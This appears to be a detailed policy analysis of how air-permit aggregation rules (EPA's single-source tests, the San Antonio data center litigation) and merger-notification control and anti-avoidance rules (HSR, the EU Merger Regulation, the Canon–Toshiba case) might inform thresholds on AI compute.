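The plant could emit just under 100 tons a year. Adding the sulfur dioxide from any one of the wells would bring the total above 100 tons, and Summit would need a Title V permit. Everyone agreed that the plant and wells were in the same industry and had the same owner, and that none of the sites touched, so the only question was whether they were adjacent.

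EPA decided that they were, because the wells and plant depended on one another and worked as a single unit to make one product. It had used similar reasoning for decades. In 1981, it treated two General Motors operations as one source when they were a mile apart and connected by a dedicated railroad. It later combined a brewery with a landfarm (a site that treats waste by spreading it on soil) six miles away, and it advised that a mine and a plant linked by a pipeline could be one source despite being 35 to 40 miles apart. The same approach led EPA to treat two fuel terminals 0.9 miles apart as separate sources because they had no functional relationship.

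In *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012), two of the three judges on the Sixth Circuit panel rejected this approach and held that "adjacent" refers only to physical proximity. EPA had argued that whether a distance is short depends on context, since a mile is short for a driver but long for someone throwing a softball. The majority replied that the purpose of a trip affects whether someone can make it, but not the distance between the two places. The majority also pointed out that EPA had rejected a functional test in 1980 and was now using one under another name. EPA's long use of this interpretation, they said, did not make it correct.

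The court sent the case back to EPA to decide whether the sites were close enough, but did not say how close they had to be. Summit's victory may have been narrower than it looked, because the nearest well was only 500 feet from the plant, and adding that well alone would have made the plant a major source.

Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. She agreed that adjacency is about distance, but thought that a functional relationship could help EPA decide whether a particular distance counted as close in a particular industry. EPA had considered distance, asking for a map and noting that a dozen or more wells appeared to be within a mile of the plant. She warned that the ruling would let the oil and gas industry "gerrymander its way out" of Title V by leaving enough space between wells or making sure that someone else owned the land between them.

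The majority and Moore each believed their own test was more predictable. The majority observed that EPA had taken nearly five years to reach a final answer, with at least 25 conference calls and a great deal of paperwork. Moore blamed the delay on ordinary bureaucracy. She argued that it was easy to see that the wells served only this plant, while a test of distance alone might require more than 100 separate decisions, one for each well. Her argument is convincing for Summit, whose pipelines made the relationship obvious, but weaker for businesses with several customers or suppliers, because EPA would have to decide how much dependence is enough.

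### The 2019 guidance on adjacency

EPA at first applied the Summit ruling only in the states covered by the Sixth Circuit, but another court rejected this in 2014 because EPA's own regulations required a consistent national policy. EPA then changed the definition of "adjacent" for the oil and gas industry in *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2016). Oil and gas sites are now adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. The shared-equipment requirement prevents regulators from combining unrelated wells that happen to be close together. It uses a functional link to narrow the test, whereas EPA's argument in Summit would have used one to broaden it.

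In 2019, Idsal extended the focus on proximity to every other industry. Under her memorandum, properties that don't touch are adjacent only if they are "nearby, side-by-side, or neighboring", with some allowance for a gap such as a right of way. A functional relationship, such as a cable or shared production line, can no longer make distant properties adjacent. But the memorandum sets no fixed distance, since what counts as near may vary by industry, so an operator with two sites half a mile apart can't tell from it whether they are adjacent.

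The memorandum also does not bind states that run their own approved permit programs, and states issue most air permits. A state may still consider functional relationships unless a court ruling prevents it. Idsal encouraged states to follow the new interpretation but not to reopen old decisions. She was particularly concerned about operators who had treated several activities as one source so that emission cuts at one could offset increases at another. EPA generally discourages these operators from later asking to have the activities counted as separate sources when that would free them from requirements.

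The National Tribal Air Association's *Fact Sheet on EPA's Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review* (2018) objected that, under EPA's 2018 draft interpretation, separated sources would become minor and avoid the controls required of major sources. EPA adopted the interpretation anyway, and it was still in effect in January 2026, according to Nasi and Wussow's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* (2026). The two lawyers advise developers that the choice of site and ownership structure can decide whether a project needs a minor permit or a major review lasting several years. This advice is legitimate, but it confirms that developers can design projects with the aggregation rule in mind.

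### The Meadowbrook letter on control

EPA narrowed the control condition a year before it narrowed adjacency. Meadowbrook Energy planned a plant in Pennsylvania that would turn landfill gas into fuel for the interstate pipeline network. The plant would be next to the Keystone Sanitary Landfill and have the same industrial code, so whether the two counted as one source depended on control. Neither company owned a stake in the other, but Meadowbrook expected to buy all of the landfill's gas, and the landfill would normally rely on Meadowbrook to take it.

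EPA's regulations do not define common control. In 1980, the agency looked to a definition from securities law, the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. In later letters, it went further and sometimes treated influence as control. It considered whether two companies shared workers, managers or equipment, and whether one depended on the other. In one such case, EPA found that the Ocean County landfill and a companion plant that produced energy from the landfill's gas were under common control.

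In its reply about Meadowbrook, EPA (2018) acknowledged that its earlier letters could support either answer, so it adopted a narrower test. One company controls another only if it can dictate decisions that could affect which air pollution requirements apply to the other company, or whether that company meets them. This power can come from ownership, a contract, or circumstances that leave the other company no real choice. Influence is not enough, and neither is power over something unrelated to pollution, such as security guards that one company provides for both sites.

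Under this test, EPA did not consider the two companies to be under common control, though Pennsylvania had the final decision. The landfill had enough flares to burn all its gas, so it could meet its legal duties even if Meadowbrook closed. Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers and did not have to accept more gas than it could process.

EPA's main argument for the change was fairness. If the two companies counted as one source, an official at the landfill might have to certify that Meadowbrook was complying with its permit, without access to Meadowbrook's equipment or records. Each company could also be liable for violations it could not prevent.

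### A supplier with one customer

The narrower test matters most for companies linked by contract. EPA gives the example of a company that must accept and process all the raw material another company produces. The producer's decisions affect how much the processor makes, and therefore how much it pollutes. But the producer does not control a processor that can decide for itself how to run its equipment and whether to expand.

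The same reasoning would apply to a power company that builds a gas plant beside a data center and agrees to sell the data center all of the plant's electricity for 15 years. The data center's demand would largely determine how long the turbines run, but this would be influence rather than control if the power company still chose the turbines, operated the pollution controls and decided whether to add capacity. If the contract instead let the data center order particular turbines to start or veto new pollution controls, a regulator could find common control, and the project could need a different permit even with the same equipment and emissions.

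A footnote in the Meadowbrook letter warns that operators should not use the new approach to evade major-source status by artificially separating a source. This resembles an anti-avoidance clause, but the letter does not bind states or explain how to recognize an artificial separation. Companies often have ordinary reasons to buy power from a specialist, such as its experience or its ability to finance the plant, so a regulator would probably need internal documents to show that the purpose was to avoid a permit.

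### When successive changes are one project

The three-part test determines which equipment belongs to a source. Project aggregation is the separate question of which changes to an existing source count together. Grouping changes matters because a change at a major source can require a New Source Review permit if it increases emissions significantly, which for nitrogen oxides means by 40 tons a year or more. If a plant adds one turbine this year and another next year, and each emits 30 tons a year, neither reaches the threshold alone, but counted as a single project they exceed it with 60 tons.

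In 2009, EPA adopted a policy of combining nominally separate changes if they are "substantially related". Being at the same plant is not enough. The changes must have a technical or economic connection, for example because one would not work, or would lose much of its value, without the other. Gibson Dunn lists the kinds of evidence that EPA identified when it returned to the question in 2018:

- the timing of the changes
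- how the company describes them for financial purposes
- what its representatives have said about them
- how far the changes depend on one another

If the second turbine needs a gas line that the company enlarged during the first project, and the company's lenders financed both turbines as one expansion, the regulator has good reason to add the turbines' emissions together.

EPA also presumes that changes three or more years apart are not substantially related. The regulator can overcome this presumption with evidence, such as a board paper showing that the company planned two turbines before starting work on the first. EPA does not presume that changes closer together are related. For example, a factory might replace a boiler and repaint its cars with a new coating in the same summer for unrelated reasons.

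A gap of years is a plausible dividing line for heavy equipment, because a company that needs two turbines loses money while it waits for the second. Three years would be far too long for AI training, where a typical run takes about 100 days. But the period is easy to change, and a time limit that leaves room for contrary evidence could be useful for successive training stages.

### Bright lines and functional tests

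A fixed rule, such as the quarter-mile limit for oil and gas, lets a company check its position on a map before it spends money. Different regulators are also more likely to reach the same answer. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, argued in Summit that a functional test would never give lasting certainty, because companies constantly add and remove wells. It also argued that the test had no clear stopping point, because pipelines connect nearly every facility in the industry to another. The majority agreed that such a test could combine equipment across the country.

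A company can get around a fixed limit of a quarter of a mile by building the second site slightly farther away. A functional test is harder to avoid because the relationship between the sites is usually the reason for building both. Summit could have spaced its wells differently, but it could not have stopped sending their gas to the plant without defeating the wells' purpose.

A power plant farther from its customer needs more land and a longer power line, which somewhat discourages developers from using distance to split a project. Putting the plant in another company's name can be much cheaper, and the Meadowbrook test makes that kind of separation more effective. The control condition therefore seems easier to avoid than the adjacency condition, at least where a developer can find an independent supplier. Creating a subsidiary would not be enough, because the parent could still dictate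 its decisions.

Distance is less of an obstacle for computing than for industrial plants, because long fiber links cost little compared with the data centers they connect. Proximity matters for air pollution because neighboring chimneys affect the same people. Regulators have less reason to consider it for compute, since chips in several states can train one model together.

### Data centers in 2026

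Since December 2025, EPA has collected its advice for data center developers on one web page, *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. The page, updated on October 1, 2026, includes the Meadowbrook letter and the 2019 memorandum on adjacency. It also includes a second letter on common control, in which EPA (2018) considered how Wisconsin's regulator had applied the Meadowbrook test to a company called Ameresco. The page creates no new rule for data centers, but developers and states can use it to see which interpretations EPA currently supports. EPA says the page's aims include speeding up the construction of data centers and their backup power.

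Local groups have started to object when states issue separate permits for a data center and its power supply. Rives reports that activists in Covington, Georgia, asked the state to put 37 backup diesel generators and 33 gas generators under one major permit instead of two minor ones. The diesel generators belong to the data center's developer, while a separate company is supplying the gas generators until the site can connect to the grid. Opponents of a $10 billion data center in North Carolina made the same argument, but the state approved two permits on August 28. Environmental groups are also threatening to sue over separately permitted gas plants at two San Antonio campuses, according to WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026).

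Such challenges depend on people finding out about the permits. The Covington activists started investigating after the state posted a notice about the project in November 2025. Their photographs later led the state to discover that the companies were installing generators without permits, and it ordered the gas supplier to stop work. EPA has proposed ending the federal requirement that states give public notice and hold hearings before issuing minor permits. States could keep their own procedures, and Ohio has said it would have that option. In a state that dropped them, a developer that divided a project into minor sources would avoid the stricter controls and might not have to notify the neighbors who could challenge the division.

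## The lawsuit over separately permitted power plants at two San Antonio data centers

In September 2026, environmental groups sued the companies behind two data center campuses in San Antonio, Texas, over how they had divided the campuses for air permits. Vantage Data Centers, a Denver company, is building the campuses on Omicron Drive and Rogers Road. VoltaGrid, a Houston power company, supplies the gas-fired plants that run them. The groups allege that each data center and its power plant are one major source of pollution, and that the companies presented them to the state as two minor ones. No court has ruled on the allegation. The dispute is about air pollution, but a cluster threshold could also raise the question of whether to count a facility that two companies share as one facility or two.

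The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), whose lawyers represent the Sierra Club and Public Citizen, set out the argument in a notice to the companies on July 22. The Clean Air Act requires private groups to give 60 days' notice before they sue.

### How two small projects grew

Vantage first planned about 32 MW of computing equipment at Omicron Drive and 48 MW at Rogers Road. Both sites would draw power from the local utility and use diesel generators as backup. Construction began in December 2023, and in February 2024 Vantage obtained minor permits for 22 generators at Omicron Drive and 33 at Rogers Road.

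According to the notice, Vantage then found it could not connect to the utility and formed what the companies call a partnership with VoltaGrid. They planned 423 MW of gas generation across the two campuses. VoltaGrid obtained a minor permit for the Omicron Drive plant in October 2024, 20 days after the date on its application, and one for Rogers Road in November 2025. In the meantime, Vantage had its own permits revised to cover 151 diesel generators, 86 at Omicron Drive and 65 at Rogers Road.

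Texas can approve such permits quickly because a company only has to register its equipment under conditions the state has already written. The University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* explains that these registrations involve no individual public notice or hearing. At least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, according to a count by Floodlight, a climate newsroom, cited in The Texas Tribune.

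The four permits could have an innocent explanation, since two companies applied at different times for different equipment. The groups allege that the aim was to avoid scrutiny and pollution controls, but they don't have to prove that aim, because the test for a single source does not depend on motive.

### Permitted and potential emissions

San Antonio's air fails the federal standard for ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react with volatile organic compounds (VOCs) in sunlight. A new source there counts as major if it could emit 50 tons a year of nitrogen oxides or of VOCs. The threshold was 100 tons until July 2024, when EPA moved the area into a more serious category. The table compares the permitted nitrogen oxide emissions with the groups' calculation of what the equipment could emit.

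| Equipment | Permitted (tons a year) | Potential, according to the groups (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Omicron Drive: 86 diesel generators (Vantage) | 99.8 | 2,017.5 |
| Omicron Drive: gas plant (VoltaGrid) | 49.97 | 1,429.6 |
| Omicron Drive: total | 149.8 | 3,447.1 |
| Rogers Road: 65 diesel generators (Vantage) | 99.5 | 1,524.9 |
| Rogers Road: gas plant (VoltaGrid) | 38.7 | 643.3 |
| Rogers Road: total | 138.2 | 2,168.2 |

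Both gas plants have permits for less than 50 tons. The diesel generators have permits for just under 100 tons, which is below the old limit but well above the current one. Vantage obtained its original permits before the limit changed and added most of the generators afterwards, so the court may have to decide which limit applies to them. Adding the two permits together would make each campus a major source under either limit, based on the companies' own figures.

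The groups' figures are much higher, at about 5,600 tons for the two campuses combined, because the groups disregard the limits in the permits. A limit lowers a source's potential to emit only if it is enforceable in practice, and the groups say these limits are not. According to the notice, the permits cap annual tonnage but don't require pollution controls, restrict operating hours or include enough monitoring to show whether a plant has stayed under the cap.

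They therefore assume that the gas engines run for all 8,760 hours of the year. For the diesel generators they assume 876 hours, because Texas lets backup generators run for a tenth of the main equipment's normal schedule. At the emission rate behind the groups' figures, the Omicron Drive generators would use up their permitted 99.8 tons after

876 × (99.8 ÷ 2,017.5) ≈ 43 hours each.

Backup generators might well run for less than that in a year without long power cuts, so Vantage's figure may be realistic. The dispute is over whether the permit requires Vantage to stay within it. The gas plant is the campus's main power supply, so short running hours can't explain its low figure. That figure presumably depends on exhaust-cleaning equipment, which the groups say the permit does not require.

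The 5,600 tons are not a forecast of actual emissions. Vantage reported about 22 tons of nitrogen oxides from its Rogers Road data center in 2025, when it was only partly in operation.

The notice also alleges that VoltaGrid wrongly left formaldehyde, which is a VOC, out of its VOC totals. For the Omicron Drive plant, VoltaGrid listed 24.29 tons of VOCs and 31.54 tons of formaldehyde, which add up to 55.8 tons. The same addition for Rogers Road gives 56.1 tons. If the groups are right, each gas plant exceeds the 50-ton limit on its own and is a major source even without an aggregation rule.

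### Are the data center and the power plant one source?

Texas uses EPA's three conditions of location, industrial grouping and control. The location condition looks easy to meet because each gas plant is on the same campus as the data center it serves, and Vantage subsidiaries own the land. The groups treat the two campuses as separate sources, so they don't need to argue about the distance between the campuses.

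For the industrial grouping, the groups rely on EPA's rule for support facilities, arguing that the gas plants exist only to power the campuses. This argument also seems strong, unless VoltaGrid can show that the plants have another use.

Control is harder to prove. Public Citizen's Texas director said that VoltaGrid owns the power plants (Davies, 2026, *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers*). In the notice, the groups say the party in control is "the Partnership, Vantage, VoltaGrid or a combination thereof". If the partnership is a legal entity that runs everything on a campus, one person controls both parts. But companies often call an ordinary supply contract a partnership, and such a contract might leave each company in charge of its own equipment.

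The notice gives no contract terms showing who decides when the engines run or which pollution controls they have. Those decisions matter most under the narrow test of control in EPA's Meadowbrook letter. VoltaGrid, not Vantage, applied in June 2026 to install larger engines at Omicron Drive and accept limits on their operation. This favors the companies because it suggests that VoltaGrid makes at least some of the relevant decisions itself, although Vantage may have a contractual right to approve them.

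The groups could answer that these companies have less choice than the landfill and Meadowbrook did. Vantage had no utility connection, and VoltaGrid built the plants for this one customer. But the groups would still have to connect this dependence to decisions about pollution, because a company can need a supplier's electricity without being able to choose the supplier's engines. The Meadowbrook letter doesn't bind Texas, so the court could also apply a broader test.

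Outside lawyers have mostly sided with the groups, but without discussing control in detail. In Inside Climate News' *Environmental Groups Contest Texas Data Centers' Air Pollution*, Wayne D'Angelo of the law firm Kelley Drye & Warren says companies can't treat generators separately to stay below the threshold, since they would all be part of the same project. That argument is persuasive for 86 generators with one owner, but less so for a gas plant that belongs to someone else. WilmerHale calls the question of combining data centers with their dedicated power plants novel.

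### Other ways for the groups to win

The groups also argue that each part is a major source on its own. If the court disregards the permit caps, all four parts exceed 50 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the groups don't need to prove common control. If the court accepts the caps but combines the parts, each campus still exceeds the limit. The companies' safest position is therefore that the caps are enforceable and the sources are separate.

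The permits for Omicron Drive add up to about 238 tons of carbon monoxide a year, which is below the limit of 250 tons. The groups can therefore win this claim only if the court both combines the parts and rejects the caps.

The groups also claim that Vantage used diesel generators as the main power source for its Rogers Road data center in 2025. They infer this because the data center was operating before VoltaGrid's plant was ready. The data center's permit allows the generators to run only as backup.

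The companies could face penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. They might also have to obtain major-source permits, which require stricter controls and offsets.

### The companies' and regulators' responses

Vantage declined to comment on the legal claims. It said it had worked closely with regulators throughout both projects and was committed to complying with the law, but it did not say whether the gas plants and data centers are separate sources. VoltaGrid did not answer repeated requests for comment from Inside Climate News.

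The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issued all four permits, did not respond to Inside Climate News either. In an earlier general statement to Floodlight, it said that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation, but it did not explain its decision about Vantage and VoltaGrid.

TCEQ's later actions suggest that it still treats the data centers as separate sources. It has been considering federal operating permits for them in the names of Vantage's subsidiaries. TCEQ scheduled a hearing on Rogers Road for May 28 (*Notice and Comment Hearing*, 2026) and one on Omicron Drive for August 17. Residents could comment on how the data centers would operate only after the companies had built much of the equipment.

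### Private enforcement and the xAI case

The case is a citizen suit, in which private people or groups ask a federal court to enforce the Clean Air Act. A regulator that has accepted two applications as separate has little reason to reconsider aggregating them, but a citizen suit lets someone else challenge that decision. Such a suit can also force companies to produce the contracts that show who controls each facility.

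The groups filed their complaint on September 21, the day after the notice period ended, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). EPA could have blocked the suit by starting its own enforcement case and pursuing it diligently. WilmerHale warned that the federal government might intervene to have the case dismissed, as it had tried in Mississippi.

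The Mississippi suit concerns 27 gas turbines in Southaven that power Colossus 2, a data center belonging to Elon Musk's xAI. The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that it ran the turbines without any air permits, so aggregation is not the main issue. In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, citing national and energy security. xAI argued separately that only the executive branch may enforce federal law, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

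On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's attempt to end the suit (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). She let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*). On October 30, she denied xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are constitutional. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

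Her rulings help the San Antonio groups, but a judge in Texas doesn't have to follow them. That judge would have to follow a decision by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for both states. xAI has already told that court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). If the Fifth Circuit accepted the constitutional objection, the San Antonio suit could end before anyone decided what counts as one source.

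Citizen suits would be harder to use to enforce compute thresholds. The San Antonio groups built their case from public permit files and land records, and some of their members live near the campuses and breathe the air. Few outsiders could tell whether two clusters were training one model, and it is less clear who could claim a personal injury from an unreported training run.

### What a ruling on control would settle

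If the case reaches the question of control, the court must decide whether a separately owned power plant is under common control with its only customer. A ruling for the groups would make it much harder for a developer to keep a plant out of the count by having another company own it. If the companies win on this question, separate ownership can keep a plant out of the count even when it is on the customer's land and serves only that customer. A trial court's ruling would not bind other courts, but regulators and developers have few other rulings to consult on this kind of project. The court could also decide the case on the permit caps or the formaldehyde figures and leave the question of control open.

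An AI developer that rents an entire cluster from an outside owner has a similar relationship with its supplier. Under a test like Meadowbrook's, the two would probably count as separate if the contract only reserved the chips, but might count as one if the contract let the developer decide how the owner built and ran the cluster.

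## Control and staged transactions in merger notification

Merger law has more detailed rules than air pollution law for deciding when one company controls another. In the United States and the European Union, companies must notify a competition authority of a large acquisition before they complete it, so that the authority can stop a harmful deal while the two businesses are still separate. The size limits are set in money and apply to figures such as the deal's price or the companies' sales. A buyer could try to stay below them by taking over a company in small stages, or by buying it through a new company that has no business of its own. Both systems therefore add the stages together and take into account the group behind the company that signs the contract.

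### The American thresholds

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires the buyer and seller to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of their deal. The parties must then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing it, according to an FTC notice in the Federal Register (2023).

The basic filing threshold is $133.9 million for deals that close on or after February 17, 2026, according to the law firm McDermott's *FTC 2026 thresholds for HSR filings, interlocking directorates* (2026). The FTC adjusts it every year to match changes in the size of the economy, whereas the Treasury has left its cash-reporting threshold at $10,000 for decades. Deals above $535.5 million require a filing regardless of the parties' size, unless an exemption applies. A deal between the two figures requires one only if one party has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and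 the other has at least $26.8 million (Mondaq, 2026).

### The ultimate parent entity

The size-of-party test seems easy to avoid with a shell company. A buyer worth billions could create a subsidiary with no sales or assets and have it make a $300 million purchase.

Buying through a small subsidiary doesn't avoid the size test, because the test applies to the whole group. The FTC defines a "person" as an ultimate parent entity, which no other entity controls, together with everything it controls directly or indirectly. If company A owns all of B, and B owns 75 percent of C, then A is the ultimate parent entity and all three are one person. The parties must count the sales and assets of the whole group even if C makes the purchase.

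An individual can also be an ultimate parent entity, so two otherwise unrelated companies belong to the same person if one individual controls both. FinCEN presumes the opposite, that businesses with a common owner are separate. But a foreign state is not an "entity" under the FTC's definitions, so two companies controlled by the same foreign government count as separate persons. A compute threshold that used this definition unchanged would not add together the clusters of two AI companies owned by the same foreign state.

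### The American tests of control

An entity controls a corporation if it holds at least 50 percent of the voting securities (shares that carry a vote for directors) or has a present contractual right to name at least half of the directors. Partnerships and other unincorporated entities usually have no such shares, so control means a right to at least 50 percent of the profits, or of the assets if the entity is dissolved.

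Since exactly half is enough for control, an entity can have two controllers. If P and Q each own half of R, both are ultimate parents of R, and R belongs to both groups. In another of the FTC's examples, one partner has a right to half of a partnership's profits and another would get 75 percent of its assets on dissolution, so both control it. Under a similar compute rule, a cluster owned equally by two developers would count in full toward each developer's total, so they couldn't halve the compute counted toward each by sharing ownership.

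Partly owned companies in the middle of a chain don't dilute control either. Suppose an investor has a right to half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each partnership has a right to a third of the profits of a joint venture. The investor's own economic share of the venture is

(½ × ⅓) + (½ × ⅓) = ⅓.

But the investor controls both partnerships, so the rules attribute all of their holdings to it. Those holdings come to two-thirds of the venture's profits, so the investor controls the venture.

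FTC staff apply these tests literally. In a letter the FTC (1996) published, one shareholder could name two directors to a company's five-seat board. One seat was empty, so the shareholder's two nominees were half of the serving directors. The staff agreed that the shareholder did not control the company, because the test counts authorized seats. Otherwise control could change whenever a director resigned, and the penalties for misjudging it are severe. Another shareholder did control the company because it held a majority of the voting stock, although it could name only one director by itself.

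### Adding a new purchase to earlier ones

When a buyer acquires voting shares, it must add their value to that of the shares it already holds in the same company. An FTC staff letter describes the calculation, which comes from section 801.13 of the FTC's rules.

Suppose a buyer pays $90 million for 15 percent of a corporation in March 2026. This is below $133.9 million, so it doesn't have to file. In November it agrees to pay $60 million for another 10 percent. If the price of the shares hasn't changed, its holding after the second purchase will be worth

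$90 million + $60 million = $150 million.

The buyer must file and wait before completing the November purchase if the parties are large enough and no exemption applies. It would have to do the same if the first purchase had been ten years earlier, because the requirement depends on the total it will hold.

Time matters more for assets such as factories or equipment. According to the FTC's overview of aggregation, a 180-day rule determines whether an earlier purchase of assets from the same seller counts. A buyer also leaves out assets it has sold. LegalFix's reprint of the rule includes an example in which a company buys assets for $45 million, sells them to an unrelated company on day 60, and agrees on day 120 to buy different assets from the original seller for another $45 million. The company doesn't add the two purchases together.

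Counting only the chips a company still holds would suit a cluster threshold, since a developer can't train a model on chips it has sold. It would work poorly for a training threshold, because the effects of earlier computation remain in the model after the chips are gone.

The American rules also leave a gap when a company sells several subsidiaries. Once a buyer acquires control of one, that subsidiary belongs to the buyer's group instead of the seller's. So if the buyer later purchases a second subsidiary from the same seller, it doesn't add the price of the first. A seller could therefore transfer a large business to a buyer one subsidiary at a time.

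### The rule against avoidance devices

Section 801.90 fills this gap with an anti-avoidance clause. It disregards any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and applies the rules to the substance of the deal.

The FTC (2010) illustrates the clause with a chain of 20 hardware stores, each a separate corporation. The owner agrees to sell the chain through five contracts, each covering four stores for $12 million, and the parties plan to complete one contract a day. Each contract is far below the Act's base threshold of $50 million (now $133.9 million after annual adjustments), but together they total $60 million. The aggregation rule doesn't combine them, because control of each group of stores passes before the next sale takes place. The FTC would treat the five contracts as one sale, since their apparent purpose is to avoid a filing.

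In its other example, two large corporations want to form a joint venture and invest more than $50 million each. One of them creates a shell subsidiary with assets of $3,000 and sells half of it to the other for $1,500. Both then invest the planned sums in exchange for more shares. Each step is exempt on its own, but the FTC would view the sequence as the formation of a large joint venture.

The government has to show purpose here, as it does in a criminal structuring case. Five sales on five successive days make the purpose fairly obvious. It would be less obvious if the owner sold four stores every six months and the buyer could show that its bank had released the money in installments.

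### Decisive influence and group turnover in the EU

The EU Merger Regulation applies to a "concentration", which means a merger of independent companies or a lasting change in who controls one. Control is the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company. Competition Policy International explains that a buyer can acquire it through shares, assets, contracts or any other means, alone or in combination, and that there is no minimum shareholding. More than half of the votes is normally enough, but the European Commission can find control with much less.

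Companies must notify the Commission of a merger if their turnover (annual sales) is high enough. Under the main test, their combined worldwide turnover must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. The test doesn't apply if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same country. An alternative test with lower thresholds covers companies with substantial sales in at least three EU countries.

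The buyer must count the turnover of its whole group, including its subsidiaries, its parent companies and their other subsidiaries. A shell company with no sales is therefore treated as having the turnover of the group that owns it. The regulation defines the group mainly by a list of specific rights, such as holding more than half of a company's capital or votes, or having the right to manage its affairs. This test is more mechanical than the broad one the EU uses to decide whether a deal transfers control.

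For the seller, the calculation counts only the business being sold, so the parties could be tempted to split a sale into parts. Article 5(2) prevents this by treating purchases of parts of a business between the same parties within two years as one concentration, dated to the last purchase.

Suppose a group with a worldwide turnover of €6 billion, including €2 billion across the EU, buys two subsidiaries from the same seller. The first, in January 2025, has an EU turnover of €180 million, and the second, in June 2026, has €140 million. Each sells in only two EU countries, so the alternative test doesn't apply. The buyer doesn't have to notify the Commission in 2025, because €180 million is below €250 million. In 2026 the two purchases together come to

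€180 million + €140 million = €320 million.

The buyer must notify the Commission before it completes the June purchase, and the notification has to cover both deals. If the buyer had waited until February 2027, more than two years after the first deal, the two would not have counted as one under Article 5(2).

The same pattern could escape the American rules. If the subsidiaries were American corporations costing $80 million and $70 million, their combined price of $150 million would be above the threshold, but the buyer wouldn't add the two prices together. The government could treat the purchases as one deal only by proving that the parties had separated them to avoid a filing. Article 5(2) requires no such proof, but it applies only if the parties are the same. A buyer who acquires one business from each of two unrelated sellers has two concentrations, even if it plans to combine the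 businesses.

### How Canon bought Toshiba Medical Systems

In 2016, Canon used an interim company to buy a Toshiba subsidiary that made medical equipment. American and European authorities both penalized the arrangement, but for different reasons. The Department of Justice's complaint in *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019) describes the steps.

In July 2015, Toshiba revealed that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. To improve its accounts, it wanted to record the proceeds of selling Toshiba Medical Systems before its financial year ended on March 31, 2016. In early March it was still negotiating with Canon, and merger reviews in several countries would have taken too long.

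The two companies had their law firms arrange the creation of MS Holding, a company with three shareholders and about $300 of capital. Toshiba then replaced the subsidiary's ordinary voting shares with three kinds of rights, and sold them on March 17:

- MS Holding bought all 20 voting shares for about $900.
- Canon bought a single non-voting share, together with options to acquire nearly 135 million new voting shares, for about $6.1 billion.

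Canon could exercise all the options for about one dollar. It could not get the $6.1 billion back, even if a competition authority blocked it from exercising them. In December, after the authorities approved the deal, Canon exercised its options and the subsidiary bought back MS Holding's shares at a fixed price.

No single step appeared to require an American filing in March. MS Holding had paid far less than the threshold, and Canon's share had no voting rights. FTC rules exempt the purchase of options that don't yet have voting rights, though exercising them later may require a filing.

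### The American case against Canon

The Justice Department relied on section 801.90 to disregard these steps, then asked who had really acquired the subsidiary. The FTC's rules assign shares to their beneficial owner, regardless of whose name is on the share register. The signs of beneficial ownership are the right to any gain in value, the risk of loss, the power to vote the shares or choose who votes them, and the power to decide whether to sell.

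MS Holding would receive a fixed amount however the subsidiary performed, so any gain or loss would fall to Canon. MS Holding formally held the votes, but the Department argued that it was not independent, because Canon had helped choose the people who ran it, briefed them and commented on its founding documents. The Department also argued that an independent owner expecting to be bought out at a fixed price would first have taken as much money as possible out of the subsidiary. MS Holding paid itself only a small fraction of the profits and did not try to sell assets.

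Canon and Toshiba had a business reason to hurry, so the Department distinguished the motive for the sale, which was to repair Toshiba's accounts, from the purpose of its structure, which was to avoid the waiting period. The companies' admission that merger reviews would keep them from completing an ordinary purchase in time was good evidence of that purpose. The FTC (2019) added that avoiding a filing harms the system even if the companies have no anticompetitive aim.

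The companies settled for $2.5 million each. The complaint had asked for at least $6.36 million from each, which was the maximum daily penalty for the 159 days from the March sale until the waiting period on their corrected filings ended:

159 × $40,000 = $6.36 million.

The case settled, so no court decided whether the Department was right about beneficial ownership. The theory could be useful for a compute rule, since a developer might have a separate company own its cluster for a fixed fee while the developer bears every gain and loss. The fixed fee wouldn't be enough by itself to show that the developer is the beneficial owner, because ordinary banks and leasing companies also receive fixed payments. Canon's part in creating and staffing MS Holding made the Department's argument much stronger.

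### The European case against Canon

The European Commission fined Canon a total of €28 million in 2019 for failing to notify the deal in time and for carrying it out before approval. Canon appealed, arguing that it had not acquired control until December 2016, after the Commission had cleared the deal.

In May 2022, the General Court of the European Union dismissed Canon's appeal (*Judgment in Case T-609/19 Canon v Commission*, 2022). It held that companies can begin to carry out a concentration before control passes. The test is whether a step contributes to the change of control, in whole or in part, in fact or in law. The court rejected Canon's argument that partial implementation would require partial control, because a company either has control or doesn't.

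To decide whether the March and December steps were one concentration, the court also asked whether the companies would have entered into each transaction in isolation. They would not have, because the March step was meant to pay Toshiba irreversibly while making Canon as certain as possible of getting the business later. From March, Canon alone could also decide who would ultimately own the subsidiary, even if the authorities refused to let Canon keep it.

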